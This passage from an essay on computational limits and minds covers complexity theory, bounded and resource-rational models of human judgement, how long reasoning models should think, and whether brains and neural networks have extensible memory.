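These solvers fail on other problems of the same size. One example is whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes, one to a hole, which takes 420 variables if each pairing of pigeon and hole has its own. Aaronson describes how standard solvers try arrangements for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees at once that there is one pigeon too many. A program that counted the pigeons would also find the answer quickly. The time a task takes therefore depends on the program as well as the task, and a bound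 on one method is only weak evidence about what a machine could do with another.

### From complexity to minds

Theorists sort problems by their best possible methods. They call a method efficient if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method, and NP is the class for which we can efficiently check a proposed solution. Satisfiability is in NP, since we can check a proposed solution against the conditions one by one. It is also NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Theorists call any problem at least this hard NP-hard. Most believe that satisfiability has no efficient method, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

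The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used satisfiability to argue against the idea that a rational person's beliefs are all consistent. One way to check a set of beliefs is to draw up a table of every combination of true and false and look for a line on which all the beliefs hold. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in 20 billion years, it couldn't finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs. The table has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, which would take some 60 billion years at that speed. People have far more than 138 beliefs, so Cherniak concluded that no real person could meet the standard.

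The number 138 overstates the difficulty, because a table is the slowest way to check, and modern solvers often handle far longer lists. But Cherniak's conclusion doesn't depend on that number. If P ≠ NP, no method can efficiently check every possible set of beliefs, so people can't always meet the standard set by a theory of rationality that requires such a check.

Aaronson suggests treating knowledge as having a method that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. Philosophers' formal models often assume instead that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Most of us can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would take much longer to find the prime factors of 1591, though the answer is the same fact. We have a fast method for multiplying and lack one for factoring, so on Aaronson's account we can know this fact when asked for the product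 but not when asked for the factors.

His best-known argument concerns a giant lookup table. Suppose two people decide whether to regard each other as conscious after exchanging at most 10²⁰ bits. In principle, we could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each. A machine with this table would converse exactly as that person does. Since the table is finite, a finite automaton could use it, so computability theory doesn't rule out a machine holding a human conversation. Anyone who thinks a machine can't do it has to base the objection on the resources it would need.

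Storing just one bit for each possible history of 406 bits, or roughly 51 characters of text, would take the table about 1.7 × 10¹²² bits, which already exceeds the cosmological ceiling. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares this to learning multiplication tables by heart. Someone who memorized every product of two three-digit numbers wouldn't have to calculate them, but would need a million entries instead of a hundred. Aaronson acknowledged that a sceptic could still guess that every program capable of human conversation must be about as wasteful as the table. He saw no good evidence for this in 2011, and language models that converse fluently on ordinary computer hardware are strong evidence against it.

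In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij turned this reasoning into a test for theories in psychology. She argued that people can only compute what is feasible with their limited resources, so a theory that says people solve a problem must explain how they could solve it in time. She thinks it would be too strict to rule out every theory that involves an NP-hard problem, although such problems seem to fail the test. Some are hard only when a particular feature of the input, called a parameter, is large. The time needed to solve these "fixed-parameter tractable" problems can grow arbitrarily fast with the parameter, but only as a fixed power of the input size *n*.

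One theory she discusses, from Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, is that we decide what to believe by sorting claims into accepted and rejected to satisfy as many constraints as possible. A positive constraint is satisfied when we accept both of two claims or reject both, and a negative one when we accept only one of them. The problem is NP-hard in general. But if there are only five negative constraints, they involve at most ten claims, which we can accept or reject in at most 1,024 ways. Each of these leaves only positive constraints, which an efficient method can handle. So a person with a thousand claims and five negative constraints would not have to consider all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of sorting the claims.

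This makes the thesis testable, since people should do well when the parameter is small and badly when it is large. But a theorist could rescue a theory by looking for a convenient parameter, unless independent evidence shows that the parameter is small in everyday life.

Perhaps people just settle for approximate answers. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how far this can help. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does. For the sorting problem with only negative constraints, that technique guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible score, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Still, 87.8 per cent may be good enough for deciding what to believe.

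### Do these theorems apply to machines of fixed size?

The hierarchy theorems and the definition of P concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a laptop or a brain only receives inputs up to some length. At those lengths, a method that counts as efficient under the definition of P can be useless even when one that counts as inefficient works well. Aaronson compares an efficient method in this sense, which takes *n*^10000 steps, with an inefficient one, which takes 1.00000001ⁿ. For an input of 1,000 symbols, the first takes 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second takes about one.

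A real example came in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that satisfiability with three variables per condition, or 3-SAT, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero, where *n* is now the number of variables. Researchers had based many other lower bounds on it. Fortnow describes the disproof, an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which also counts the solutions.

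Stefan Szeider of TU Wien then calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any time. He found that even the faster of its two versions tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. So although the discovery overturned a central assumption of the field, it doesn't help with our 400 variables.

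The objection is therefore right about many theorems, but some lower bounds hold at a definite size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved one in the 1970s and published it in full in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002). Their bound concerns a simple logical language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A typical true sentence is "every non-empty finite set has a member whose successor is not in the set." We can always check whether a sentence is true by turning it into a finite automaton, but the automaton can be enormous.

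Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ logic gates to decide correctly whether any given sentence of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language is true. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe. In outline, the proof starts by counting. There are far more yes-or-no functions of a few hundred bits than there are small circuits, so some of these functions need huge circuits. A short sentence in the language can describe one such function, so a circuit that judges all short sentences must be able to compute it.

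A computer can reuse its gates, which a circuit of this kind can't. But we can draw a computer's run as a circuit by copying its gates once for each step, so the number of gates times the number of steps must still be at least 10¹²⁵, whatever program the computer runs and whatever table is prepared in advance. That is 100,000 times Lloyd's limit for the whole universe.

The theorem shows only that any feasible machine gets at least one of these sentences wrong or fails to answer it. Most sentences people care about may be easy, and the program MONA decides many of them in practice. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for satisfiability with 400 variables. So fixed machines have limits that come from their resources alone, but so far we can prove such limits only for problems much harder than the ones in Cherniak's and van Rooij's arguments.

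### What is settled, and what an answer to P versus NP would change

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several other old questions in late 2026. One was whether random choices can make up for a very small memory. A machine whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can store little more than a few positions in the input, each of which takes 20 bits if the input has a million symbols. L is the class of problems such a machine can solve, and BPL is the class it can solve if it may also make random choices and occasionally be wrong.

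A machine with little memory can use coin tosses to find out whether two points in a maze are connected. It wanders at random from one point and sees whether it reaches the other, remembering only where it is. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a way to solve this problem without coin tosses. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof that the same is possible for every problem in BPL, so L = BPL. Randomness therefore saves such a machine at most a constant factor in memory. A version of the proof for the proof checker Lean followed within days, according to *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

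In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers, which both use every product that takes one entry from each row and column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant efficiently, but the proofs show that they can't do the same for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's bound is the stronger of the two. If we take its unspecified constant to be 1, the permanent of a table with 1,000 rows and columns requires at least about 3 million operations, only three times the number of entries. Real computers can also do more than add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*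 (2026) explains that the method doesn't carry over to them.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* for Computational Complexity. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights.

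If P = NP and we had a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, computers could find any mathematical proof of reasonable length, as Kurt Gödel saw in a letter of 1956, and could break most of the codes that protect the internet. They could also routinely check a thousand beliefs for consistency, and van Rooij would no longer need small parameters to explain how people could solve the NP-complete problems that some theories attribute to them. But even if P = NP, the algorithm might take *n*^10000 steps, which would be too slow for practical use.

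A proof that P ≠ NP would change less in practice, since theorists already assume it and today's solvers would work as well as before. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wonders what a fast algorithm for NP problems could still do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't. A proof that P ≠ NP would matter more to Cherniak's and van Rooij's arguments, which rest on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. It would confirm that assumption, but only as a claim about inputs of unlimited length.

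## The view that behaviour is the best use of limited resources

Limits on time and memory can make a task impossible, but they can also change the best way to do it. A chess player with three hours can compare several plans in depth, while one with three minutes may do better playing the first decent move. On this view, many characteristic mistakes are side effects of the strategy that works best within such limits. If that is right, we should be able to predict the mistakes from the limits.

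### Good enough, and the cost of thinking

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that people have neither the time nor the mental capacity for this. Lieder et al. (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, recount his example of chess, where finding the best move would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations, roughly the number of operations that Lloyd estimated the universe could have performed.

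Simon called his alternative bounded rationality. He suggested that people often "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, this person may take it without looking at the other five.

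Satisficing doesn't specify how good a choice must be. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program that met this standard would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best choice of move before its time runs out. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and can be harder than choosing a move.

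### The best program a machine can run

Two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, got round this problem in 1995 by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the best program for a machine M as

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax V(*l*, M, E), over all programs *l* that M can run.

E is the set of situations the machine may face, each with a probability. V is the average score that M gets in those situations when it runs *l*, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. A machine that runs this program is bounded-optimal. The formula has no separate term for thinking time because the world carries on while the program runs, so any harm from delay already lowers the score. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out is scored as having lost the game.

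A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one must have the best expected tournament score. So some program always meets this standard, while perfect rationality may require moves that no program can find in time. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour feasible for a machine if some program produces it at the right moment, which is stricter than Turing's computability, where a program only has to produce the right answer eventually.

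They work through a smaller case, a machine that reads the addresses on letters and has to finish each one before the next arrives. It has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points on average if they finish in time. If the next letter always comes after 8 seconds, the machine should use the 7-second method. If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second method finishes in time on only 30 per cent of letters and earns 0.21 points on average. The 5-second method finishes in time on half of them and earns 0.25, so the machine should use it even though it is less accurate.

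Limited memory can also change the best strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, players with unlimited powers of reasoning defect in every round. They have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, so they have nothing to lose in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that finite automata can mostly cooperate in this game if they don't have too many states. An automaton with fewer than 100 states can't cooperate for 99 rounds and defect only in the last, because it gets stuck in a loop before then, like the automaton that tries to multiply.

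### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people, with the brain as the machine. They score each mental strategy by the expected value of its result minus the expected cost of the time and effort it takes. Their method has five steps:

1. State the problem that some mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which operations the mind can use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
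3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's answers and response times.
5. If they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed operations and costs and start again, unless the assumptions are already realistic.

Deriving a strategy from the assumptions can reveal one that nobody has thought of, whereas psychologists usually start from the behaviour and think up a process that would produce it. Lieder and his co-workers had a computer search for the best strategy in a game where players choose between bets and click to uncover the payoffs. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. No psychologist had described this strategy, but a follow-up experiment found that people do use it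 under those conditions.

People don't always match the derived strategy so well. In studies of planning, they achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but only about 55 per cent of their planning steps matched the best strategy. Nearly optimal results are therefore weak evidence that people use the optimal method.

### Deciding from a few samples

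Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask in *One and Done?* how many possibilities a person should imagine before making a choice. For example, a driver going to the airport must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She can imagine one way the traffic might be today (a sample) and see which route would be faster. She can then imagine other cases and take the route that is faster in most of them.

In a simplified version, each sample independently points to the right route 70 per cent of the time. Three samples give the right majority if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4 per cent. If each sample takes half a second and the driver makes many such choices in a row, she gets these results:

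| Samples | Accuracy | Correct answers per minute, if acting takes 10 seconds | Correct answers per minute, if acting takes 1 second | Correct minus wrong answers per minute, if acting takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 3.00 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 4.00 | 28.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 4.09 | 18.8 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 4.02 | 14.3 | 11.6 |

When acting takes 10 seconds, three samples are best, because another second of thought adds little to the total time. One sample beats three or five when acting takes 1 second, but a blind guess is even better because mistakes carry no penalty. If every mistake cancels out a correct answer, as in the last column, guessing gains nothing and one sample is best.

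In the model that Vul and colleagues actually use, extra samples help even less. If the bridge is faster on 70 per cent of days like this one, a driver who always takes it is right 70 per cent of the time, and more thought cannot improve on that. A driver who imagines a single day takes the bridge 70 per cent of the time, so she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. If we average over all possible degrees of uncertainty, one sample is right about 67 per cent of the time, three samples 70 per cent and a perfect calculation 75 per cent. A random guess is right 50 per cent of the time, so the first sample gives about two thirds of the improvement that a perfect calculation would. Vul and colleagues find that when a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

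When one of two options pays off more often, people should always choose it, but many choose each option about as often as it pays off. Deciding from one sample would explain this well-known mistake, called probability matching. The model also predicts that people will take more samples when more is at stake, and Lieder and Griffiths note that people move towards always choosing the better option as the payments rise.

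Other evidence comes from everyday predictions. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the ideal one, and the answers were spread out much like real baking times, as though each person had thought of one or two cakes. The same spread would appear if each person knew of only one or two cakes. But in other experiments, several guesses by the same person had independent errors, which fits sampling better than one fixed opinion.

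### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates, though the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called the anchor, and adjust their estimate but stop too soon.

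Lieder et al. argue that stopping early can be the best policy. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and considers small random changes to the estimate, always accepting those that make it more plausible and sometimes accepting others. Each step takes the same amount of time and, on average, reduces the remaining bias by a constant factor, so later steps remove less bias than earlier ones.

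For instance, suppose an anchor is 16 minutes off, each adjustment halves the error, and a person loses 10 points for each minute of error that remains. The first adjustment saves 80 points, the second 40, the third 20 and the fourth 10. If she also loses 15 points for the time each adjustment takes, she should stop after three, with an estimate still 2 minutes too close to the anchor. If she loses 30 points for that time instead, she should stop after two, with an estimate 4 minutes too close.

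Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with predictions about buses. Participants saw ten examples of when a bus had left. They were then told when a passenger had reached the stop, and they clicked on a timeline to predict when he would depart. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. The task had four versions, in which participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. Each of the 24 people in the final analysis did all four.

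In a second experiment, 43 people first said whether the passenger would depart before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. They predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 after an early one. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor towards the correct answer, as a share of the whole distance. For the first experiment, the anchor is an estimate of each person's own starting guess.

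| What cost points | Own starting guess | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

The model predicts the largest adjustments when participants lose points only for errors, the smallest when they lose points only for time, and intermediate adjustments in the other two versions. The results of both experiments followed that order, although each figure has an uncertainty of ±5 to 11 percentage points.

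The model didn't predict the percentages. A person who loses points for time but not for errors would score best by clicking at once, without adjusting at all. Participants still moved about a fifth to a quarter of the way, presumably because they wanted to be right. Anyone who thinks people try harder when accuracy is rewarded would also have expected much of this pattern. Because the experiments had only two levels of each penalty, Lieder and colleagues can't say whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

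Later evidence is less favourable. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) reported four studies with 898 participants. The studies couldn't confirm that people with less time give estimates closer to the anchor, and in two of them the anchoring effect disappeared. The model they tested has people adjust in only one direction, whereas the model of Lieder et al. lets people go back and forth. But both models predict more bias when people have less time, so the result counts against both. The bus experiments are good evidence that people respond to costs in one task, but they don't establish that anchoring in general comes from saving time.

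### Can the right costs explain anything?

An obvious objection is that theorists can explain any behaviour by choosing how much time and effort matter. If someone gives up on a puzzle after five seconds, we can always say that a sixth second wouldn't have been worth the effort. The bus experiments are open to this objection because people were also motivated by a wish to be right, which the experimenters hadn't set or measured.

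Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger and call step 5 of their method "a double-edged sword". They reply that researchers should measure limits such as processing speed and working memory separately, and should judge a model by how well it predicts results it wasn't built to explain. They also admit that researchers often have to estimate the resources that thinking uses by fitting the model to behaviour.

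The theory can fail when the experimenter controls how much people lose by taking longer. In one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and earn points for saying whether more of them are going left or right. Psychologists can calculate how much evidence a person should collect to earn the most points per second. People collect more than that and so take too long to decide.

Another objection is that finding the best strategy may itself be intractable. Nobody could search through 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ programs to find the best chess player for an 8-megabyte computer. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the search for people, so a person only has to use the resulting rule of thumb.

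This helps, but evolution and learning are also limited to a finite number of steps. If no feasible process can find the best strategy, they can't be relied on to find it either, so van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis applies to the search for a strategy as well as to the strategy itself. Lieder and Griffiths partly concede this. They weaken their standard to the best strategy given what people and their ancestors have learned about the world, and they don't expect people to meet even that standard perfectly. The weaker standard is more believable, but its predictions are less definite because many strategies may do almost equally well.

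Russell and Subramanian have a similar answer for machines. For simple ones like the letter sorter, they show how to construct the best program efficiently. For others, they propose a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well on hard enough tasks as the best program does on the original machine.

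### How long should a language model reason?

A language model that writes a chain of thought has to decide when to stop and answer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the standard way to analyse such a choice. The value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the decision, minus a penalty for the time and computing it uses. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and another thousand tokens carry a penalty of 0.05 points. The model should continue if those tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 70 per cent, but stop if they would raise it only from 95 to 97 per cent.

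A model that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. A search for a proof may gain nothing for nine thousand tokens and succeed in the next thousand, so the model also has to estimate how promising the whole search is.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses this analysis to compare people with reasoning models, language models trained to write long chains of thought. People may give up quickly on a problem they fail to solve, while the models can write very long chains and still fail. One explanation is that the models' estimated chance of success stays high for longer. Another is that the expected gain in accuracy from continuing is the same for both, but a person also has to consider the time and effort. A long failed attempt isn't necessarily a mistake, because a policy of persisting may solve more problems overall.

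*MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking by these models as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. It adds a controller that repeatedly decides whether the model should continue, change direction or stop. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues had instead built the trade-off into training, with a reward that penalized unnecessary reasoning. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces their work back to Russell and Subramanian, and extends the problem to requests that change while the model works on them.

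*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't divide their computation well among questions. This is harder to excuse than a long chain of reasoning on one question, which we can call wasteful only if we know what a token is worth. If a thousand tokens would add 2 percentage points to the chance of success on one question and 10 on another, a model with a fixed budget should use them on the second, whatever a token is worth.

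It is also easier to establish how much computation a language model uses, and how heavily that use is penalised, than it is for a person, because developers choose the training rewards and can count every token. If training rewards correct answers and does not penalise length, a model that keeps reasoning for as long as it helps at all is doing what its training rewarded. A user who pays for each token and waits for the answer may still want the model to stop sooner.

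## Whether a brain has memory that fixed rules can keep extending

A person without pencil and paper has to rely on the brain's own memory. The brain may be able to write to a store and later read from a chosen place in it, as a laptop does. The same rules could then work with a bigger store. Or the brain may only have a very large number of states, like a finite automaton, and then more memory would also require new rules.

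### The argument for a store with addresses

C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argued that the brain has a memory store in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). Trettenbrein (2016) summarizes their reasoning with approval in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*. Gallistel and King start from the fact that a Turing machine, unlike a finite automaton, can write down a symbol, find it later and bring it back to the part that computes. They complain that neuroscientists have mostly ignored how a brain does these three things.

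Suppose a bird hides 100 seeds, each in any of 1,000 places. It can do this in 10³⁰⁰ ways, but about 1,000 bits are enough to tell them apart, so a brain can easily have enough states. Using those states is harder. If the brain has an addressable store, one rule (look up where seed number *n* is, fly there, cross it off) works for every seed. Otherwise, the bird's wiring has to link each state to the right flight.

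Gallistel and King also claim that even insect navigation requires the powers of a Turing machine, but this claim is too strong. After wandering in search of food, a desert ant heads almost straight home, so it must keep a running total of its movements. But an ant that stays within 200 metres of the nest and knows its position to the nearest centimetre needs at most 1.6 billion totals. 31 bits are enough to represent them, and a finite automaton could have a state for each. Such examples show that a memory store would be efficient, but they don't show that the animal must have one.

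### The case against the synapse

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories by changing its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. When two neurons fire together, the synapse between them grows stronger. Gallistel and King object that the strength of a synapse is a single number that mixes several facts. As Pavlov knew, how strongly a dog associates a bell with food depends on many features of its training. If a strength of 12 is the product of two such features, they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and nobody can work out which from the strength alone. Gallistel and King also think a synapse is too big to be the basic unit of memory, since it takes two neurons and many molecules. They suggest looking at DNA and RNA, which store symbols in single molecules.

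Trettenbrein adds evidence from experiments:

- In neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, a long-term memory survived after researchers had eliminated the synapses that grew during learning.
- Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, learned the interval between two stimuli even when their input had no pattern in time. The cell itself seems to keep the interval.
- A drug that blocks protein synthesis made animals forget their training. Researchers still brought the memory back by using light to activate the neurons they had tagged during that training.
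- Learning a new movement creates new synapses, but synapses come and go so quickly, even without learning, that these should soon vanish. Motor memories can last a lifetime.

None of this rules out memory in synapses. The objection about mixed facts applies to a single synapse, and a hundred synapses can hold a hundred separate numbers. The memory that came back under light may have depended on which neurons were connected rather than on how strongly. The rapid turnover is harder to explain, though Trettenbrein suggests that the brain may keep retrieving its memories and storing them again. The Purkinje cells are the best evidence for memory inside a cell, but storing one interval requires much less than a store with addresses. Most of these experiments concern where the brain keeps its memories, and keeping a memory in a molecule instead of a synapse would not make it easier to look up.

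### RNA as a tape

Akhlaghpour has worked out how a cell could compute using RNA as memory. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and a cell can lengthen it by adding units, so the rules for editing it need not limit its length. A Turing machine made of RNA would need enzymes far more elaborate than the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, and biologists would probably have noticed them. He therefore uses combinatory logic, which works by rewriting strings and can compute anything a Turing machine can.

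One standard rule turns "K *x* *y*" into "*x*", deleting the second of two pieces. An enzyme could do this by cutting the strand and joining the ends. The cell has to match opening and closing brackets to find where each piece stops, and RNA can do this by folding so that matching stretches pair up. In the most plausible version of the theory, cutting and joining at fixed distances from marker sequences is enough for every rule.

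So universal computation may be easy to achieve with a cell's chemistry, but nobody has found a cell that does it. Akhlaghpour notes that cells copy most of the human genome into RNA, but only 1.74 per cent of it ends up in the finished messages that guide protein-making. He suggests that the rest may hold programs and data. Other biologists think most of it is junk. To account for thought, the theory would also have to explain how electrical signals could write to RNA and retrieve a result within a fraction of a second.

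### Addresses made of synapses

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes how ordinary synapses could provide a memory store with addresses. Each memory has two parts, a key for finding it and a value that holds its content. To recall something, the brain compares a query with all the keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best.

In the simplest version, keys and values are lists of numbers, and each number is the activity of one neuron. When the brain stores a memory, every synapse from a key neuron to a value neuron grows by the product of their activities. A query *q* then returns

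(*q*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + (*q*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + …,

where *q*·*k*₁ measures how well the query matches the first key. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the query is (1, 0). The matches are 1 and 0.6, so the answer is the first value plus 60 per cent of the second. A transformer avoids much of this mixing by putting the matches through an exponential function and scaling the results to add up to 1. If we first multiply both matches by ten, the weights become 98 and 2 per cent.

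This directly answers Gallistel and King, since a network of synapses can write, find and read memories. Gershman and colleagues propose that the keys are in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure that people need to remember events, and the values are in the neocortex. In birds that hide food, the hippocampus had a different pattern of activity for each of over 100 caches, even for several at the same site, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food. People can also tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as though they had found the key before fetching the value. And when people try to recall the list before last, their success depends on the length of that list and not on the length of the last one, so new memories evidently don't push out old ones as they would in a full store.

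The birds are the strongest of these examples. The example of people judging whether they know an answer is weaker, because they might do so by retrieving part of it. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how a brain could implement such a memory. A computer also needs more than a store with keys. To work through a list in order, it needs a fixed rule that produces the next key from the current one, however long the list is.

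### Computing with states alone

Parts of the brain may compute without memory that can keep growing. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* (Hilty and Miller, 2026) models a piece of cortex as a finite automaton. Its states are attractors, patterns of activity that sustain themselves until an input moves the network to another. Mice provide some evidence for such states. When they watch a series of cues, activity in their parietal cortex jumps between patterns, and the next pattern depends on both the cue and the current pattern, just as an automaton's next state depends on its input and current state.

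The model's building block is a pair of neuron groups, one that excites and one that inhibits. The pair can be silent or steadily active, and the same brief pulse can switch it on or off. It is on after an odd number of pulses and off after an even number, so a single pair works as a two-state automaton. Twenty pairs have about a million on-off combinations, though some of them may not be stable. Hilty and Miller show that networks of many pairs can decide between two options by adding up a series of cues. Like animals, the networks give extra weight to the first and last cues.

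No such network can recognize mirrored strings of every length, but experimenters can test animals and people only on short ones, which some automaton can always get right. Correct answers alone therefore can't show that a brain has a store. Testing lengths the learner has never practised is more informative. A learner with a general rule and spare memory can be expected to handle the next length, unlike an automaton that has learned the mirrored strings of up to six symbols one by one. Monkeys and crows that have learned short nested sequences can extend the pattern to longer ones.

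### From short strings to long ones

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran this kind of test on neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained 20,910 networks on short examples of 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two binary numbers, and tested them on longer ones. Standard recurrent networks and transformers failed on tasks that a finite automaton cannot do. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that learn what to keep and what to discard, could also do some tasks that need a counter. Only networks with a built-in stack or tape succeeded on harder tasks. Some networks without a stack or tape fitted their training examples perfectly but still failed on longer ones, no matter how much more they were trained.

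*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027; preprint released November 2026) attributes these failures to what a network bases its decisions on. It compares two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol with its position, then looks up the positions in reverse order. If it was trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it should do at position 41. The other learner moves a counter up one step for each symbol it receives and down one step for each symbol it outputs. Each output depends on which symbol it received the last time the counter was at its current value, but not on the value itself.

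He and Wu use the term "coordinate" for a quantity, such as a position, that keeps taking new values as the input grows. They use "coincidence" for whether two things match, which has the same two possible values at every input length. The second learner's next step depends only on whether it is receiving input or producing output, which symbol it receives and which symbol it finds. That makes eight possible situations, and the learner has encountered all of them by the time it has reversed strings of two symbols.

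For any learner that reads a coordinate, we can construct a twin that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on some longer input, by changing its answers only for coordinate values that never appeared in training. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented a similar operation, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. A child who has only added numbers below 57 has seen no evidence against quus.

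A learner that reads only coincidences has no such gap:

1. It has a finite number of situations and a finite number of possible actions in each, so it can follow only finitely many rules. With eight situations and three actions, for instance, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules.
2. Every wrong rule fails on some input, so it has a shortest input on which it fails.
3. Take the longest of these shortest failures. A learner that is right on every input up to that length can't be following any of the wrong rules. It is therefore right on every longer input that its memory can hold.

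This proves that a finite set of examples is enough, but the set may be enormous. A learner with spare states can use them to count symbols and change its behaviour after, say, the thousandth. The more spare states it has, the later the mistake can first appear. Short examples are enough only if the learner also happens to find the right procedure.

### Counting 2,310 moments with 28 units

The second learner needs a counter that looks the same from every position. To do this, a finite counter must loop back to its start, like a clock face. A single ring of 2,310 units would work, with the activity moving one unit at each step. He and Wu instead use five small rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 units, which all step together. After 40 steps, the rings are at positions 0, 1, 0, 5 and 7, the remainders of 40 divided by each ring's length.

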